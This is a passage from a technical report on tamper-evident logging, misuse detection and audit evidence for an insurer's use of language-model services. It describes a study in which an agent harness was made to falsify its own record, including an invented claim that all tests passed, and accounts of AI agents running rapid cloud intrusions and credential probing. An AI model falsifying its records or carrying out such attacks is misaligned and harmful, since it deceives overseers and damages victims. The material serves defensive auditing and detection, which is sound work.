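One precaution is to replace the signing key often. The gateway could do this every hour by creating a new key, signing the new public key with the old private key, and then destroying the old private key. An intruder who breaks in at 15:20 finds only the private key created at 15:00, so they can't forge signatures for the morning's log entries. An auditor who trusts the first public key can check all the others in turn.

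This works against an intruder who arrives later, but not against an administrator who has controlled the gateway all along and secretly kept a copy of every key. Someone can also delete the newest entries without forging anything, which researchers call a truncation attack.

An outside timestamp also helps against the dishonest administrator. The insurer sends the root of its Merkle tree to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. No medical text leaves the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says such a commitment proves only that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. If somebody rebuilds the December log in March, the new root won't match the December timestamp, and an honest authority won't issue a backdated one. But the authority never sees the log, so it will also timestamp a log that contains false entries.

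The insurer also has to decide how often to request a timestamp. With hourly timestamps, almost 42,000 calls can be unprotected until the next one, compared with about 700 if it requests one every minute.

Write-once storage prevents changes instead of only revealing them. AWS's *object lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a file or change its lock, so an intruder who obtains that permission can too. In compliance mode, nobody, not even the root user, can delete or overwrite the file before the set date or move that date earlier.

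Compliance mode also prevents anyone from shortening a retention period that was set too long by mistake. If an administrator locks the content log for 1,900 days instead of 190, the insurer must store it for more than five years. The separate encryption key for each applicant limits the harm, because the insurer can still delete the keys on time. The insurer can test the retention period in governance mode first.

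A lock protects a log file only after the file reaches storage, and closing an entire AWS account removes even locked files. The insurer should therefore keep its logs in a separate account with different administrators, and allow the gateway only to add files there. An intruder on the gateway could then stop the logging or send false entries, but couldn't change or delete earlier logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals and waivers in the same protected trail as technical events, so that an auditor can also find out who authorised a change.

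AWS already does some of this for CloudTrail, if the customer turns on validation. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, an hourly digest file lists the hashes of the log files delivered in the past hour, along with the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with its own key, so the insurer's administrators can't forge one. AWS provides a command that checks the files, starting with the newest digest in the chosen period and working backwards. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, a customer can use this check to find out whether anyone changed or deleted a file after delivery. The check can't detect missing Mantle calls if nobody had selected Mantle's data events, because CloudTrail never recorded those calls.

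### Calls that never reach the log

Zhao proves that sealing a log can't make up for missing entries. The proof compares two possible histories of the same day. In one, an agent takes two actions, both approved. In the other, it also takes a third, unapproved action and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes and signatures. A check that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't establish that every action was approved.

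Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw tested a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and stores each decision in a hash chain. In one experiment, the database used a faster setting that confirms an entry before it is on disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs, and the log lost seven decisions that the client had already received, at least one in each run. Every chain still passed its checks because only the newest entries were missing, which left a shorter but unbroken chain.

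With the safe setting, the system saves each decision before answering and refuses the request if it can't save. Shaw tested this in 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a broken network connection or a full disk. Clients received 125,112 decisions, and Shaw found all of them in the chain.

The insurer's gateway could follow the same rule and save a log entry before it passes a prompt to a model. The medical summaries would then stop whenever logging stopped, for example because a disk was full. This seems the better choice for an application that affects prices, but the underwriters should know about it in advance.

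Saving first also takes time. A single chain in Shaw's test sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with the five repetitions ranging from 19.4 to 63.9, and 99% of answers arrived within half a second. The insurer averages twelve calls a second over a full day, but about 35 if they all arrive in eight working hours. That is faster than the slowest repetition, so one chain might not keep up. Four separate chains handled about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. The test ran on one laptop, so the insurer would have to measure the speed on its own servers.

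An entry saved before a call doesn't prove that the call succeeded. In the 70 runs, 287 requests got no answer even though the chain held a decision for them, and 4,548 answers came too late for the client to use.

### "Hearsay" and the second writer

The most thorough test so far of whether logs have a second writer covers harnesses, the programs that run AI agents. A harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the only record of what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for programming, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three frameworks kept a log that the harness could only add to, but the harness itself wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict.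 A model from a second company also found no framework that qualified.

The researchers then gave a harness called aider a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, claiming that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness had calculated its hashes over the false text and nobody changed that text afterwards.

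Careful reading didn't help much either. In a test where a script had changed one detail in some of the records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human volunteers, with three reading each record, caught 37% of the altered records.

A ledger outside the harness provided a second record. One part logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other logged every program the agent started and every file it changed. A script compared the ledger with the harness's record to find text that appeared in only one of them. The harness had omitted any text found only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten any text found only in its own record.

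In November 2026 the researchers set their comparison rules before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. They then altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 altered copies, with all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions detected. The search for invented or rewritten text raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The rules were still strict enough to catch mismatches, since the script flagged all 199 clean records from this and an earlier test when the researchers compared them with the ledger of a different task.

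The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 clean records. Nobody had tampered with these records, but a harness called SWE-agent had left out 37 of the 412 tool calls the model made. More than half of the missing calls came from replies in which the model sent several calls at once. SWE-agent rejected each such reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

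The results have several limits:

- The researchers tested five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, none longer than seven minutes. An agent that works on medical files for a day may produce messier records.
- Each record format needs its own rules. In an earlier test the script caught 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 clean records, until the researchers added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. The number then fell to one.
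- A model that knew the rules tried to sneak in 100 false passages. The original rules missed the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence. The researchers repaired the rules after the first 50 attempts, and the repaired version caught all of the next 50.
- Nobody checks the prompts that the harness writes. The last tool output of a run is also a weak spot, because the harness never sends it back to the model.
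- A company that controls both the harness and the ledger can falsify both.

To address the last problem, the researchers checked the ledger against copies that the company doesn't hold. They retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. A zero-retention agreement would give the insurer's applicants more privacy, but the insurer would lose this outside record of what the model wrote.

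A second writer's log also can't always show whether the recorded information is true. In a further experiment, a harness reported to the model that a failed test had passed, and recorded the same false result. The log of messages to the model contained the false result too. Only the log of programs held the real result, and it exposed the false report in all 11 runs where the harness made one. Similarly, the insurer's gateway can confirm that the model mentioned a heart condition, and the document store can confirm that a letter did. If the hospital wrote the letter about the wrong patient, both logs will be accurate but the applicant will still pay too much.

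The insurer already has most of what it needs for a second log writer. The gateway records what passes between its agent and the model, and the document store records which files the agent opened. The agent must not be able to write to either log, and preferably different employees should manage the two logs.

### Reconciling the insurer's counts

Reconciliation means comparing separate records of the same events and explaining the differences. For one day of traffic through Bedrock's runtime endpoint, the insurer might find this:

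| Record | Written by | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | Insurer | 400,000 calls |
| Gateway log | Insurer | 401,500 attempts; 2.612 billion tokens |
| CloudTrail, without completion events and duplicates | AWS | 403,500 calls |
| Bill | AWS | 2.625 billion tokens |

The gateway recorded 1,500 more attempts than the application recorded calls. If the attempt numbers show 1,500 retries, that difference is harmless.

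The 2,000 extra calls in CloudTrail are harder to explain. AWS probably ran these calls rather than recording some calls twice, because the bill includes 13 million more tokens than the gateway recorded, about what 2,000 calls of average length would use. The insurer can list the extra calls by looking for AWS request IDs that don't appear in the gateway's log, then check the identity and IP address of each.

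- If the calls came from the gateway's own identity and address, the gateway probably lost its entries or someone removed them. An intruder on the gateway could also have made the calls without logging them.
- Another of the insurer's roles suggests a program that bypasses the gateway.
- An unfamiliar address suggests a stolen credential.

A mismatch between the two records does not by itself establish its cause. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a mail gateway delivered four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contained only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record identifies the sender.

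The opposite mismatch, a call in the gateway's log that AWS never recorded, may be a request that failed on the way to AWS. It could also be an invented entry or a gap in AWS's log. A provider's record can be incomplete, as OpenAI's lost audit events show.

Totals can agree by accident, for example when the gateway's log lacks one real call and contains one invented call. The insurer should therefore match individual request IDs in both directions and use the totals only as a quick first check. It should also wait until late entries have arrived and use the same time zone throughout.

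It's safer to investigate each call that retries and delays don't explain than to ignore differences below a threshold such as half a percent. At a million calls a day, that threshold could leave up to 5,000 calls unexplained every day.

Logs from the insurer's own vLLM server are harder to reconcile because no outside provider records or bills the calls. The reverse proxy in front of the server can keep the second log if a different team runs the proxy, but this is weaker evidence than AWS's record because both teams work for the same company. A call that goes directly to a forgotten server will be missing from every record.

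### What Agent Flight Recorder costs

Agent Flight Recorder reports the overhead of combining these seals. Its prototype adds each agent action to a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 actions. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's hash and publishes the result on a public blockchain, which serves as the outside copy.

Recording an action took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one action in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. At a million calls a day, the insurer would store about half a gigabyte of records a day, and its underwriters would not notice the delays.

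The cost of publishing depends almost entirely on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The insurer would pay $23 a day on the cheaper network and almost $69,000 a day on Ethereum. These figures are projections from fees on a test network and assume a price for the currency.

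A company can fork its log by keeping two versions of its history and showing a different one to each party. Each version is consistent, so the hash chain and the Merkle tree caught none of the ten forks in the test. Only the comparison with the hashes published outside the company revealed the forks, and it caught all ten.

The insurer probably doesn't need a blockchain to show that its logs are complete and unaltered, because it can name a timestamp authority in its contracts with hospitals and auditors. According to the paper's own comparison, hash chains and write-once storage are enough for an internal audit, and a timestamp authority may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain if the parties agree on one beforehand. A blockchain makes more sense for strangers who haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

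Nearly all the test data was artificial, with only 38 actions from real agents. The paper also states that completeness was not a goal. If an action bypasses the recorder, all the seals will still verify.

### Checking which model the provider ran

The provider can confirm the insurer's count of calls, but the insurer must trust the provider about which model answered them. A provider could save money by secretly using a smaller model or running the promised one with less precise numbers. It could also bill for tokens it never generated.

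Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose a spot check that keeps the model secret:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the promised model, which ties it to that model without revealing it.
2. During each call, the provider stores the scores from which the model chose each token. It sends the customer a hash of these scores with the answer.
3. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests. Only after receiving an answer does the auditor ask for proof.
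4. The provider recalculates that answer with the promised model at full precision, and proves how far the stored scores are from the recalculated ones.

Small differences are normal because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, but a different model produces much larger ones. In tests on open-weight models, the check flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller substitute, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from the promised model at reduced precision. The estimated false alarm rate is less than one in 100,000 honest answers.

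A check that rarely detects cheating can still be enough if the auditor sends many requests. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those. Each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of at least one alarm. But to protect honest providers, the researchers would reject a provider only after four alarms in a day. At 3,000 requests a day, that lowers the daily chance of catching this cheat to roughly one in three, though a provider that kept cheating for a month would almost certainly be caught.

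Storing the scores slowed the model service by 1% or less. Each proof, however, takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 proofs take as long as at least 1.2 million ordinary answers, which is more than the insurer's entire daily traffic. This much computation makes sense only for a provider that answers billions of requests a day and shares one audit among all its customers.

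The insurer also can't use the method without the provider's cooperation. The method assumes that the provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests and can't recognise the auditor. Guo and colleagues advertise a system without trusted hardware, but their prototype produces its proofs inside a protected area of an ordinary processor (a TDX enclave), so the auditor has to trust that hardware. They didn't test overbilling separately, relying instead on a mathematical argument that it would show up in the same way as a substituted model.

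A provider that passed every audit could still have used a cheaper model for a few calls. The audits can give the insurer good reason to trust the service in general, but they can't prove which model wrote the applicant's summary in December.

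## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

If the insurer compares its logs with a provider's bill once a day, it may not learn of a stolen credential until the next morning. A thief can spend a great deal overnight, so the insurer also has to watch its logs as entries arrive and know in advance how to disable a credential.

### Signs of a stolen credential

Thieves usually check how useful a stolen credential is before they use it heavily. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines two scripts that test lists of stolen AWS credentials for access to Bedrock. McCloskey, who works for the monitoring company Datadog, found the scripts on VirusTotal, a public collection of suspicious files.

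Such a test leaves a recognisable sequence of calls in the victim's logs. The caller requests its own identity details from AWS, lists the available models in one region after another, and then sends a one-word prompt with the answer limited to four tokens. One of the scripts can also look up the account's promotional credits. The test call costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so it won't trigger a spending alarm.

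The combination is very unlike the normal behavior of the underwriting application, which has its model names in its settings and sends prompts of several thousand tokens. Two credential-theft platforms that Datadog studied earlier followed much the same order but used a different command for the test call. McCloskey therefore advises defenders to watch for both `Converse` and `InvokeModel`.

Some thieves skip the usual identity check. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment by Entro, which sells protection for machine credentials. Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, and the first attempt to use one came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. The thieves looked up the account's spending and which models it could run, then tried hundreds of times to run them, but the keys' permissions blocked these attempts. None of the thieves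 made the identity check. Cabra thinks thieves avoid it because defenders watch for it, though a few planted keys are weak evidence of a general habit. Either way, an alarm that goes off only after every expected step happens in order would have missed them.

One thief in the experiment requested the list of available models nine times in a row from a web browser. Requests made with a program's key normally come from a software library, so a browser is unusual. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock console activity* describes an alarm for a similar mismatch, in which someone uses an access key to make calls that should come only from AWS's web console.

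| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A list of models, then very short calls | Access log, with the length in the content log | A developer is trying the service for the first time |
| Calls in a new region or to a new model | Access log for every region, including unused ones | An administrator has planned a move or an upgrade |
| A new network, or a browser using a program's key | Access log | The company has changed its internet connection |
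| Someone reads or changes the content log's settings | Administrative log | An administrator is checking the logs |
| Higher limits, new keys or newly activated models | Administrative log | The business is growing |
| A program looks up the bill or the remaining credits | Administrative log | The finance department has a new report |

An intruder can leave signs without switching off a log. In a November 2025 intrusion that Sysdig investigated, the intruder checked that the content log was already off before running any models, according to Security Buzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin*. The stolen identity could read almost everything, and Sysdig found that the intruder had used it to list Bedrock's models, agents and knowledge bases, as well as resources in ten other AWS services. The insurer's application has no reason to check log settings or list resources, so even a harmless-looking read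 of the log settings deserves an alarm.

An intruder's changes may have no obvious purpose. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes an intruder who disconnected six AWS services from a victim's organisation, including one that looks for overly broad access. The investigators couldn't work out why, because the change affected only new accounts and the intruder had followed the order of the list on the screen. An employee who sees an unexplained change should therefore ask who made it before guessing what an intruder would gain.

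The unexpected activation of a service is a stronger sign of misuse, because a company knows which services it meant to use. Sugue reports that Google's investigators advise treating any unauthorised activation of AI models as a critical security incident.

Most of these signs depend on AWS's access log. If a thief uses a copied OpenAI or Anthropic key from another machine, the calls bypass the insurer's gateway and appear only in the provider's usage figures, as an increase the insurer can't explain.

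### From a log entry to an alarm

A ready-made rule from the software company Elastic looks for two of the steps together, raising an alarm when a long-term AWS key lists Bedrock's models and then runs one within 15 minutes, as shown in the copy on detection.fyi. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, the rule runs every ten minutes and searches the previous half hour. The alarm can therefore come ten minutes after the entry reaches the log, and an entry that arrives more than half an hour late may never trigger it.

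The rule's false alarms typically come from developers using Bedrock for the first time. Elastic suggests checking that the person is a known engineer, and moving programs from long-term keys to roles so that normal traffic no longer triggers the rule. The insurer's applications already use roles, so the rule should raise few false alarms there. But it wouldn't catch a thief who copied temporary credentials from the underwriting application's server. To detect that, the insurer needs a second rule that covers its roles.

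### Spending rate times time

The direct loss from a stolen credential is the rate of spending multiplied by the time until access ends. If the half a million calls linked to Jet Night account for its victim's entire bill of almost $1 million, the thieves spent about $125,000 an hour for eight hours, or $2 a call. This estimate may be too high because the published accounts don't include the time of each charge. Google's other benchmark, more than $100,000 in a day, averages about $4,200 an hour.

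| Time until access ends | At $1,700 an hour, as in the Mexican case | At $100,000 a day | At $125,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $570 | $1,400 | $42,000 |
| 1 hour | $1,700 | $4,200 | $125,000 |
| 8 hours | $14,000 | $33,000 | $1 million |
| 24 hours | $41,000 | $100,000 | $3 million |

An access token that lasts 20 minutes limits one theft to the top row, as long as the thief can't get another token.

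If someone checks the bill at 9 a.m. every day, a theft that starts at 1 a.m. will go unnoticed for eight hours, and one that starts just after a check will go unnoticed for a full day.

Monitoring the logs reveals misuse much sooner than checking the bill, but it still takes time. Suppose a log entry takes five minutes to arrive, the detection rule runs ten minutes later, and an employee needs another fifteen minutes to understand the alarm and disable the key. The thief has then had half an hour of access, which costs the insurer $62,500 at the highest rate. A token that expired after 20 minutes would have cost the insurer less, even without monitoring.

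### Alerts and hard caps

A spending alert sends someone a message when charges pass a set amount, while a hard cap makes the service refuse further calls. Many companies have only an alert but believe they have a cap, perhaps because both settings are called a "budget".

Billing alerts can also arrive too late, because cloud companies often take hours to turn usage into charges. A thief running up $125,000 an hour passes a $10,000 alert threshold in under five minutes, but if the billing data is eight hours old, the alert arrives when the loss is already $1 million. A spending cap that relies on the same data is just as late. The insurer should look for limits that count tokens or requests as they happen, such as a provider's quota for each model. Google recommends spending caps, model quotas and keys restricted to certain models.

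The gateway can also count tokens immediately, but its cap applies only to calls that go through it, so it doesn't limit calls made elsewhere with a stolen provider key.

Suppose the insurer normally spends $20,000 a day on its million calls, or two cents a call. If all the calls arrive in eight working hours, it spends $2,500 an hour, and it might cap the underwriting application at $5,000 an hour. A thief who made calls for eight hours overnight under that cap could cost the insurer $40,000 instead of $1 million.

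But at $125,000 an hour, the thief uses up each hour's allowance in 2.4 minutes. If the theft continues into the morning, the underwriters will have no summaries for most of each hour. The cap prevents a large bill but causes an outage. That is usually the less serious problem, though an attacker who only wanted to stop the insurer's work could cause an outage deliberately.

Giving each application its own cap limits the damage, because a theft from the monthly report then doesn't stop the medical summaries. The cap should be zero for the old cloud account that hosts the careers page. An organisation-wide policy that denies all model calls from that account has the same effect. The people who run the applications shouldn't be able to raise their own caps, because an intruder who took over one of their accounts would raise the cap first.

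### The price of a sensitive alarm

If the insurer sets every alarm as tightly as possible, it will get too many false alarms. Checking the traffic of twenty applications every minute means 28,800 checks a day. If ordinary fluctuations trip a tight threshold in one check out of a thousand, the insurer will get about 29 false alarms a day. At fifteen minutes each, they will take an employee more than seven hours to review. If there is one real theft a year, the employee will get more than 10,000 false alarms for every theft, and will start closing alarms unread long before the theft happens.

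A looser threshold that raises a false alarm once in ten thousand checks produces about three false alarms a day, or three quarters of an hour of work. But it could also miss thefts. Jet Night's burst would raise the insurer's traffic to only about 2.4 times normal, so an alarm set at triple the normal number of calls would not go off during a million-dollar theft.

Tracking spending instead of the number of calls solves much of this problem. At $2 a call, the same burst would raise spending from an average of about $830 an hour to almost $126,000, roughly 150 times as much. Even a thief who made only one such call a second would raise spending almost tenfold, while adding just 8% to the traffic. The insurer can get token counts from the gateway or the provider's usage figures and multiply them by the published prices without waiting for the bill. A thief who sends short prompts to a cheap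 model would still be hard to spot, but would also cost the insurer much less.

Some signs of misuse are specific enough for a program to act on without human approval. If the underwriting application's role starts making calls from outside the insurer's network, the insurer can disable the role automatically. An unusual amount of spending is more ambiguous, so a person should review it first. A ten-minute outage in working hours would interrupt about 21,000 calls, so the underwriting department will soon object to an automatic shutoff that triggers by mistake every week.

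### Cutting off access, in order

Once someone has confirmed a theft, each minute may cost about $2,100, so the insurer should have the following steps written down and rehearsed.

1. **Preserve the logs.** An employee suspends the programs that delete old entries and copies anything that will soon expire, including the provider's records. The employee also saves the current permissions of the stolen identity, because the next step changes them. If the logs already go to write-once storage in a separate account, this takes a minute or two. If it would take an hour, a second person should start on the next step at once.
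2. **Disable the identity.** On AWS, an explicit denial of every action is enough. This step comes before deleting keys because a working identity may be able to create new ones.
3. **Revoke its keys and sessions.** Sessions and access tokens can outlive the key or rule behind them, so the insurer may also have to remove the service account's own access.
4. **Look for credentials the intruder created.** The search starts at the first suspicious entry in the administrative log, not at the alarm. It covers new users, keys, roles, invitations and federation rules, and also deletions, since an intruder who uses "burn and rotate" leaves few accounts behind. For each new identity, the insurer repeats the previous two steps.
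5. **Contact the provider.** The provider can block calls from its side, look up request IDs and explain charges that the insurer can't match to its logs. An early report may also help in a dispute over the bill.
6. **Restore the service.** The insurer first closes the route that the intruder used, then issues new credentials from a clean machine. It runs its log test again, in case the intruder changed a setting, and watches for refused calls with the old credentials.

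The third and fourth steps are easy to skip once the spending has stopped and responders want to finish. But the intruder may have created a second key on the first day, and that key may stay unused for weeks.

The insurer also has to find out whether the thief only ran models or also accessed medical text. If personal data has leaked, the GDPR generally gives the insurer 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority. Lawyers should therefore join the investigation early instead of waiting for the technical staff to finish.

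### Three intrusions from late 2026

Attackers now use AI agents for much of this work. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report a surge of successful attacks within three weeks in November and describe the attacks as noisy and very fast. Both work for Wiz, which sells tools to detect such attacks, but the published cases support their claim about speed.

**CyberStrikeAI.** Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs an AI-run intrusion from CloudTrail records. The calls came at almost 400 a second, too fast for any employee to interrupt. An alarm based on calls per minute might not have gone off either, because the burst would add only 56 calls to the roughly 720 that the insurer's applications make each minute. To detect it, the insurer would have to count each identity's calls per second.

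The intrusion as a whole was much slower. It involved eight identities in four AWS accounts over 16 days, which is plenty of time to carry out the response steps if someone starts them. A company that disabled one identity and stopped there could have left the intruder with the other seven, which is why the search for further credentials matters.

Refused calls are among the most useful signs of an intruder, since a well-configured application rarely makes calls it isn't permitted to make. But an analyst who sees them might wrongly conclude that the permissions worked. In AntiFox-linked attacks on AWS customers, intruders reached production secrets even though AWS had blocked some of their calls, according to eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026).

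After any series of refused calls, the insurer should search for successful calls by the same identity and from the same addresses. eSecurity Planet warns that gaps in CloudTrail affect detection. Where the log may be incomplete, replacing every secret the identity could have read is safer than replacing only those that appear in it.

The AI search company Perplexity disclosed in December that an AI agent had spent two weeks looking for credentials that would give it access to Bedrock. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) summarises and quotes the company's write-up. The attacker opened a few disposable accounts in late October and explored slowly. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and the next day it sent about 9,300 and 12,700 in two 15-minute bursts.

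Many of these requests were attempts to make Perplexity's servers fetch cloud credentials from an internal address and return them, a technique called server-side request forgery. Perplexity says its checks blocked every attempt. Its own agent platform detected the probing in the application logs and alerted the security team.

The agent never got a Bedrock credential, so the usual signs of a stolen one would not have appeared, and the evidence was in other logs. The first burst averaged about 62 requests a second and peaked above 200, which would stand out almost anywhere. The two later bursts averaged about 10 and 14 a second, close to the insurer's normal traffic, so they were harder to spot. The attacker also spread the requests over more than 40 email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. If the addresses shared the three bursts equally, each sent only about 240 requests, so a limit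 on each address would have had little effect.

The agent also guessed the names of secret files in Perplexity's storage. CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours, or between four and five a minute. They used more than 3,300 different names, which pointed to guessing. A program with a broken link could fail at the same rate, but it would request the same file repeatedly. AWS records requests for individual files as data events, so a company that hadn't selected those events for logging would have no record of the lookups.

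This is the company's account of its own success, so it may be biased. But it includes evidence from the attacker, who had left more than 10,000 files open to anyone on the server that ran the campaign. Perplexity's team found them during the attack. The files showed that the agent had marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later went back to 19 of them. When defenders see an attack stop, the attacker may still return to the same route.

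The files also revealed attacks on other companies, and Perplexity identified and warned two of them. At one of the two, the agent found a customer's access credential in the history of a code repository. Someone had deleted the credential from the code but never revoked it, and the agent used it to take administrative control of the customer's workspace. Rules for spotting unusual traffic might have caught the agent at that point, but revoking the credential on the day it was deleted would have prevented the takeover.

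### What providers check

Providers see traffic from all their customers, so they can notice patterns that a single victim can't. They also have to deal with customers who open accounts under false names. If a sign-up page asks only for an email address, an attacker with 40 disposable addresses can open 40 accounts.

Some checks are minimal. According to AWS documentation quoted by McCloskey, Anthropic requires first-time customers to submit a form describing their use case before they run its models on Bedrock. Customers can submit it once per account or once for a whole organisation. Until then, AWS refuses every call to a Claude model from the account, and one of the scripts McCloskey examined checks for this refusal. The form can therefore delay a thief who steals a key to an account that has never used Claude, unless the customer has already submitted it for the whole organisation. If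 the insurer has done so, the check no longer protects even its careers page account.

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models, and it let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. Identity verification like this makes fake accounts more expensive, because a fraudster needs a supply of people or documents and not just email addresses. It doesn't stop a thief who has stolen the insurer's key, because the thief uses the insurer's verified account. Stricter checks on new customers may therefore even raise the price of stolen access.

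Providers also commonly start new customers with low limits and raise them as the customer pays its bills. A low limit reduces what a fraudster can take from one account, but fraudsters can get around it by opening many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to copy its models. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and trained their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

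That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary developer could make in a week, so looking at the accounts one by one would have revealed little. Anthropic said it linked accounts using evidence such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also said that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its count or attribution. But the method makes sense, because giving thousands of accounts separate payment cards and usage patterns is much harder than replacing an email address.

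Regional bans are hard to enforce. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by businesses from countries it doesn't serve. A provider that relies on IP addresses will miss anyone who uses a proxy, and resellers offer proxies. Bans also push some people with harmless purposes, such as the Russian student in Sysdig's sample, towards stolen access.

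Verification also has drawbacks for honest users. A provider or contractor that collects passports and face scans creates another store of sensitive data that thieves could target. People may have good reasons not to connect their legal name to what they ask a model, such as when they are researching an illness or a government's abuses. Others have no accepted document, or live in a country whose documents the provider doesn't recognise. These objections are weaker when a provider asks for ID only from customers who want very high limits or its most capable models than when it checks everybody. A business like the insurer could probably prove its identity with company records, without an employee's passport.

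Linking accounts can also produce false matches. Two unrelated start-ups in the same shared office may have the same IP address, and a contractor may use one payment card for several clients. If a provider mistakes the insurer for part of a fraudulent network, it may suspend every key at once, and the medical summaries on that route will suddenly stop. The insurer should find out beforehand how to reach someone at each provider who can reverse a suspension, and test whether the underwriting application can switch to one of its other two routes in the meantime.

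## Turning controls and logs into compliance evidence

If a provider suspends the insurer's keys by mistake, the insurer has to convince only that provider that its traffic is legitimate. Auditors, regulators and hospitals will ask for much more evidence, often about events many months old. Compliance evidence consists of records that let an outsider check that a required control existed and worked over a stated period. These records are much easier to collect while the controls are running than to find once the auditor arrives.

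### From obligation to test

An obligation in a law, standard or contract leads to a control, which is something the insurer does to meet it. The control leaves records, and an auditor tests those records, knowing beforehand which result would count as a failure. For the control "only approved service accounts can call the model", the chain might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Under HIPAA's Security Rule, only "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights" may reach systems with electronic health data |
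| Control | The model services accept calls only from the gateway's service account, and the gateway accepts calls only from approved applications |
| Record | The policy, the exported settings, the change history, the access log and failed attempts |
| Test | Compare every account that called a model with the accounts approved on that day |

Suppose the audit covers 1 January to 30 June 2027, and the insurer has twenty approved applications.

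The policy lists the approved accounts and the people who may add more. It needs a version number and an approval date before 1 January. By itself, it shows only what the insurer intended.

The exported settings show what the systems enforced at the moment of export. They should include the organisation-wide AWS policy, the federation rules at the developer, the reverse proxy's settings for vLLM and the gateway's list of accounts. If the insurer exports just its Bedrock settings, it has evidence for only one of its three routes. Each export should record the time, the account number and the command that produced it, so that the auditor can repeat the export.

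The change history connects the 1 January export with the 30 June export. The auditor starts with the January settings, applies each logged change in order, and should arrive at the June settings. Each change also needs an approval. Ojewale and colleagues describe a fictional bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot, and note that companies often scatter such information across configuration files, software build logs and email threads. Keeping approvals in the same trail as the changes avoids this.

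In the insurer's history, the auditor finds that an administrator gave an account called report-test access to the gateway on 9 March and removed that access on 11 March. Nobody had approved it. The January and June exports list the same twenty applications, so comparing them would not have revealed the temporary access.

The auditor can group the roughly 181 million calls in the six-month access log by account and day, which reduces them to 3,623 rows. Twenty applications have one row for each of the 181 days, and report-test, which made 312 calls, has three. If someone had deleted both March entries from the change history, the January and June settings would still have matched, but the 312 calls in the access log would have revealed the account. These checks don't require reading anyone's medical file.

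The failed attempt comes from the insurer's regular log test, which sends each service a call from an account without permission. The reason for the refusal matters because, on Anthropic's API, a 403 error shows that the permission rule works, but a 401 error indicates only a problem with the key. An approved account should make the same call from the same machine at the same time and succeed, because otherwise the refusal may only mean that the network was down.

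Even a well-designed test in which access is refused shows only that the tested account was blocked at that time. The test account was refused every hour on 9, 10 and 11 March, while report-test was calling the model.

The insurer should report the March account to the auditor as an exception, with the administrator's explanation and the results of a search for similar cases. Writing an approval in July and dating it March would falsify the record, which is more serious than the original small failure.

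### What each regime asks for

| Regime | Access | Logging | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 15(5): resist outsiders who try to alter the system's use or results | Articles 12 and 26(6): record events automatically and keep the logs | The system's provider, and later the authorities |
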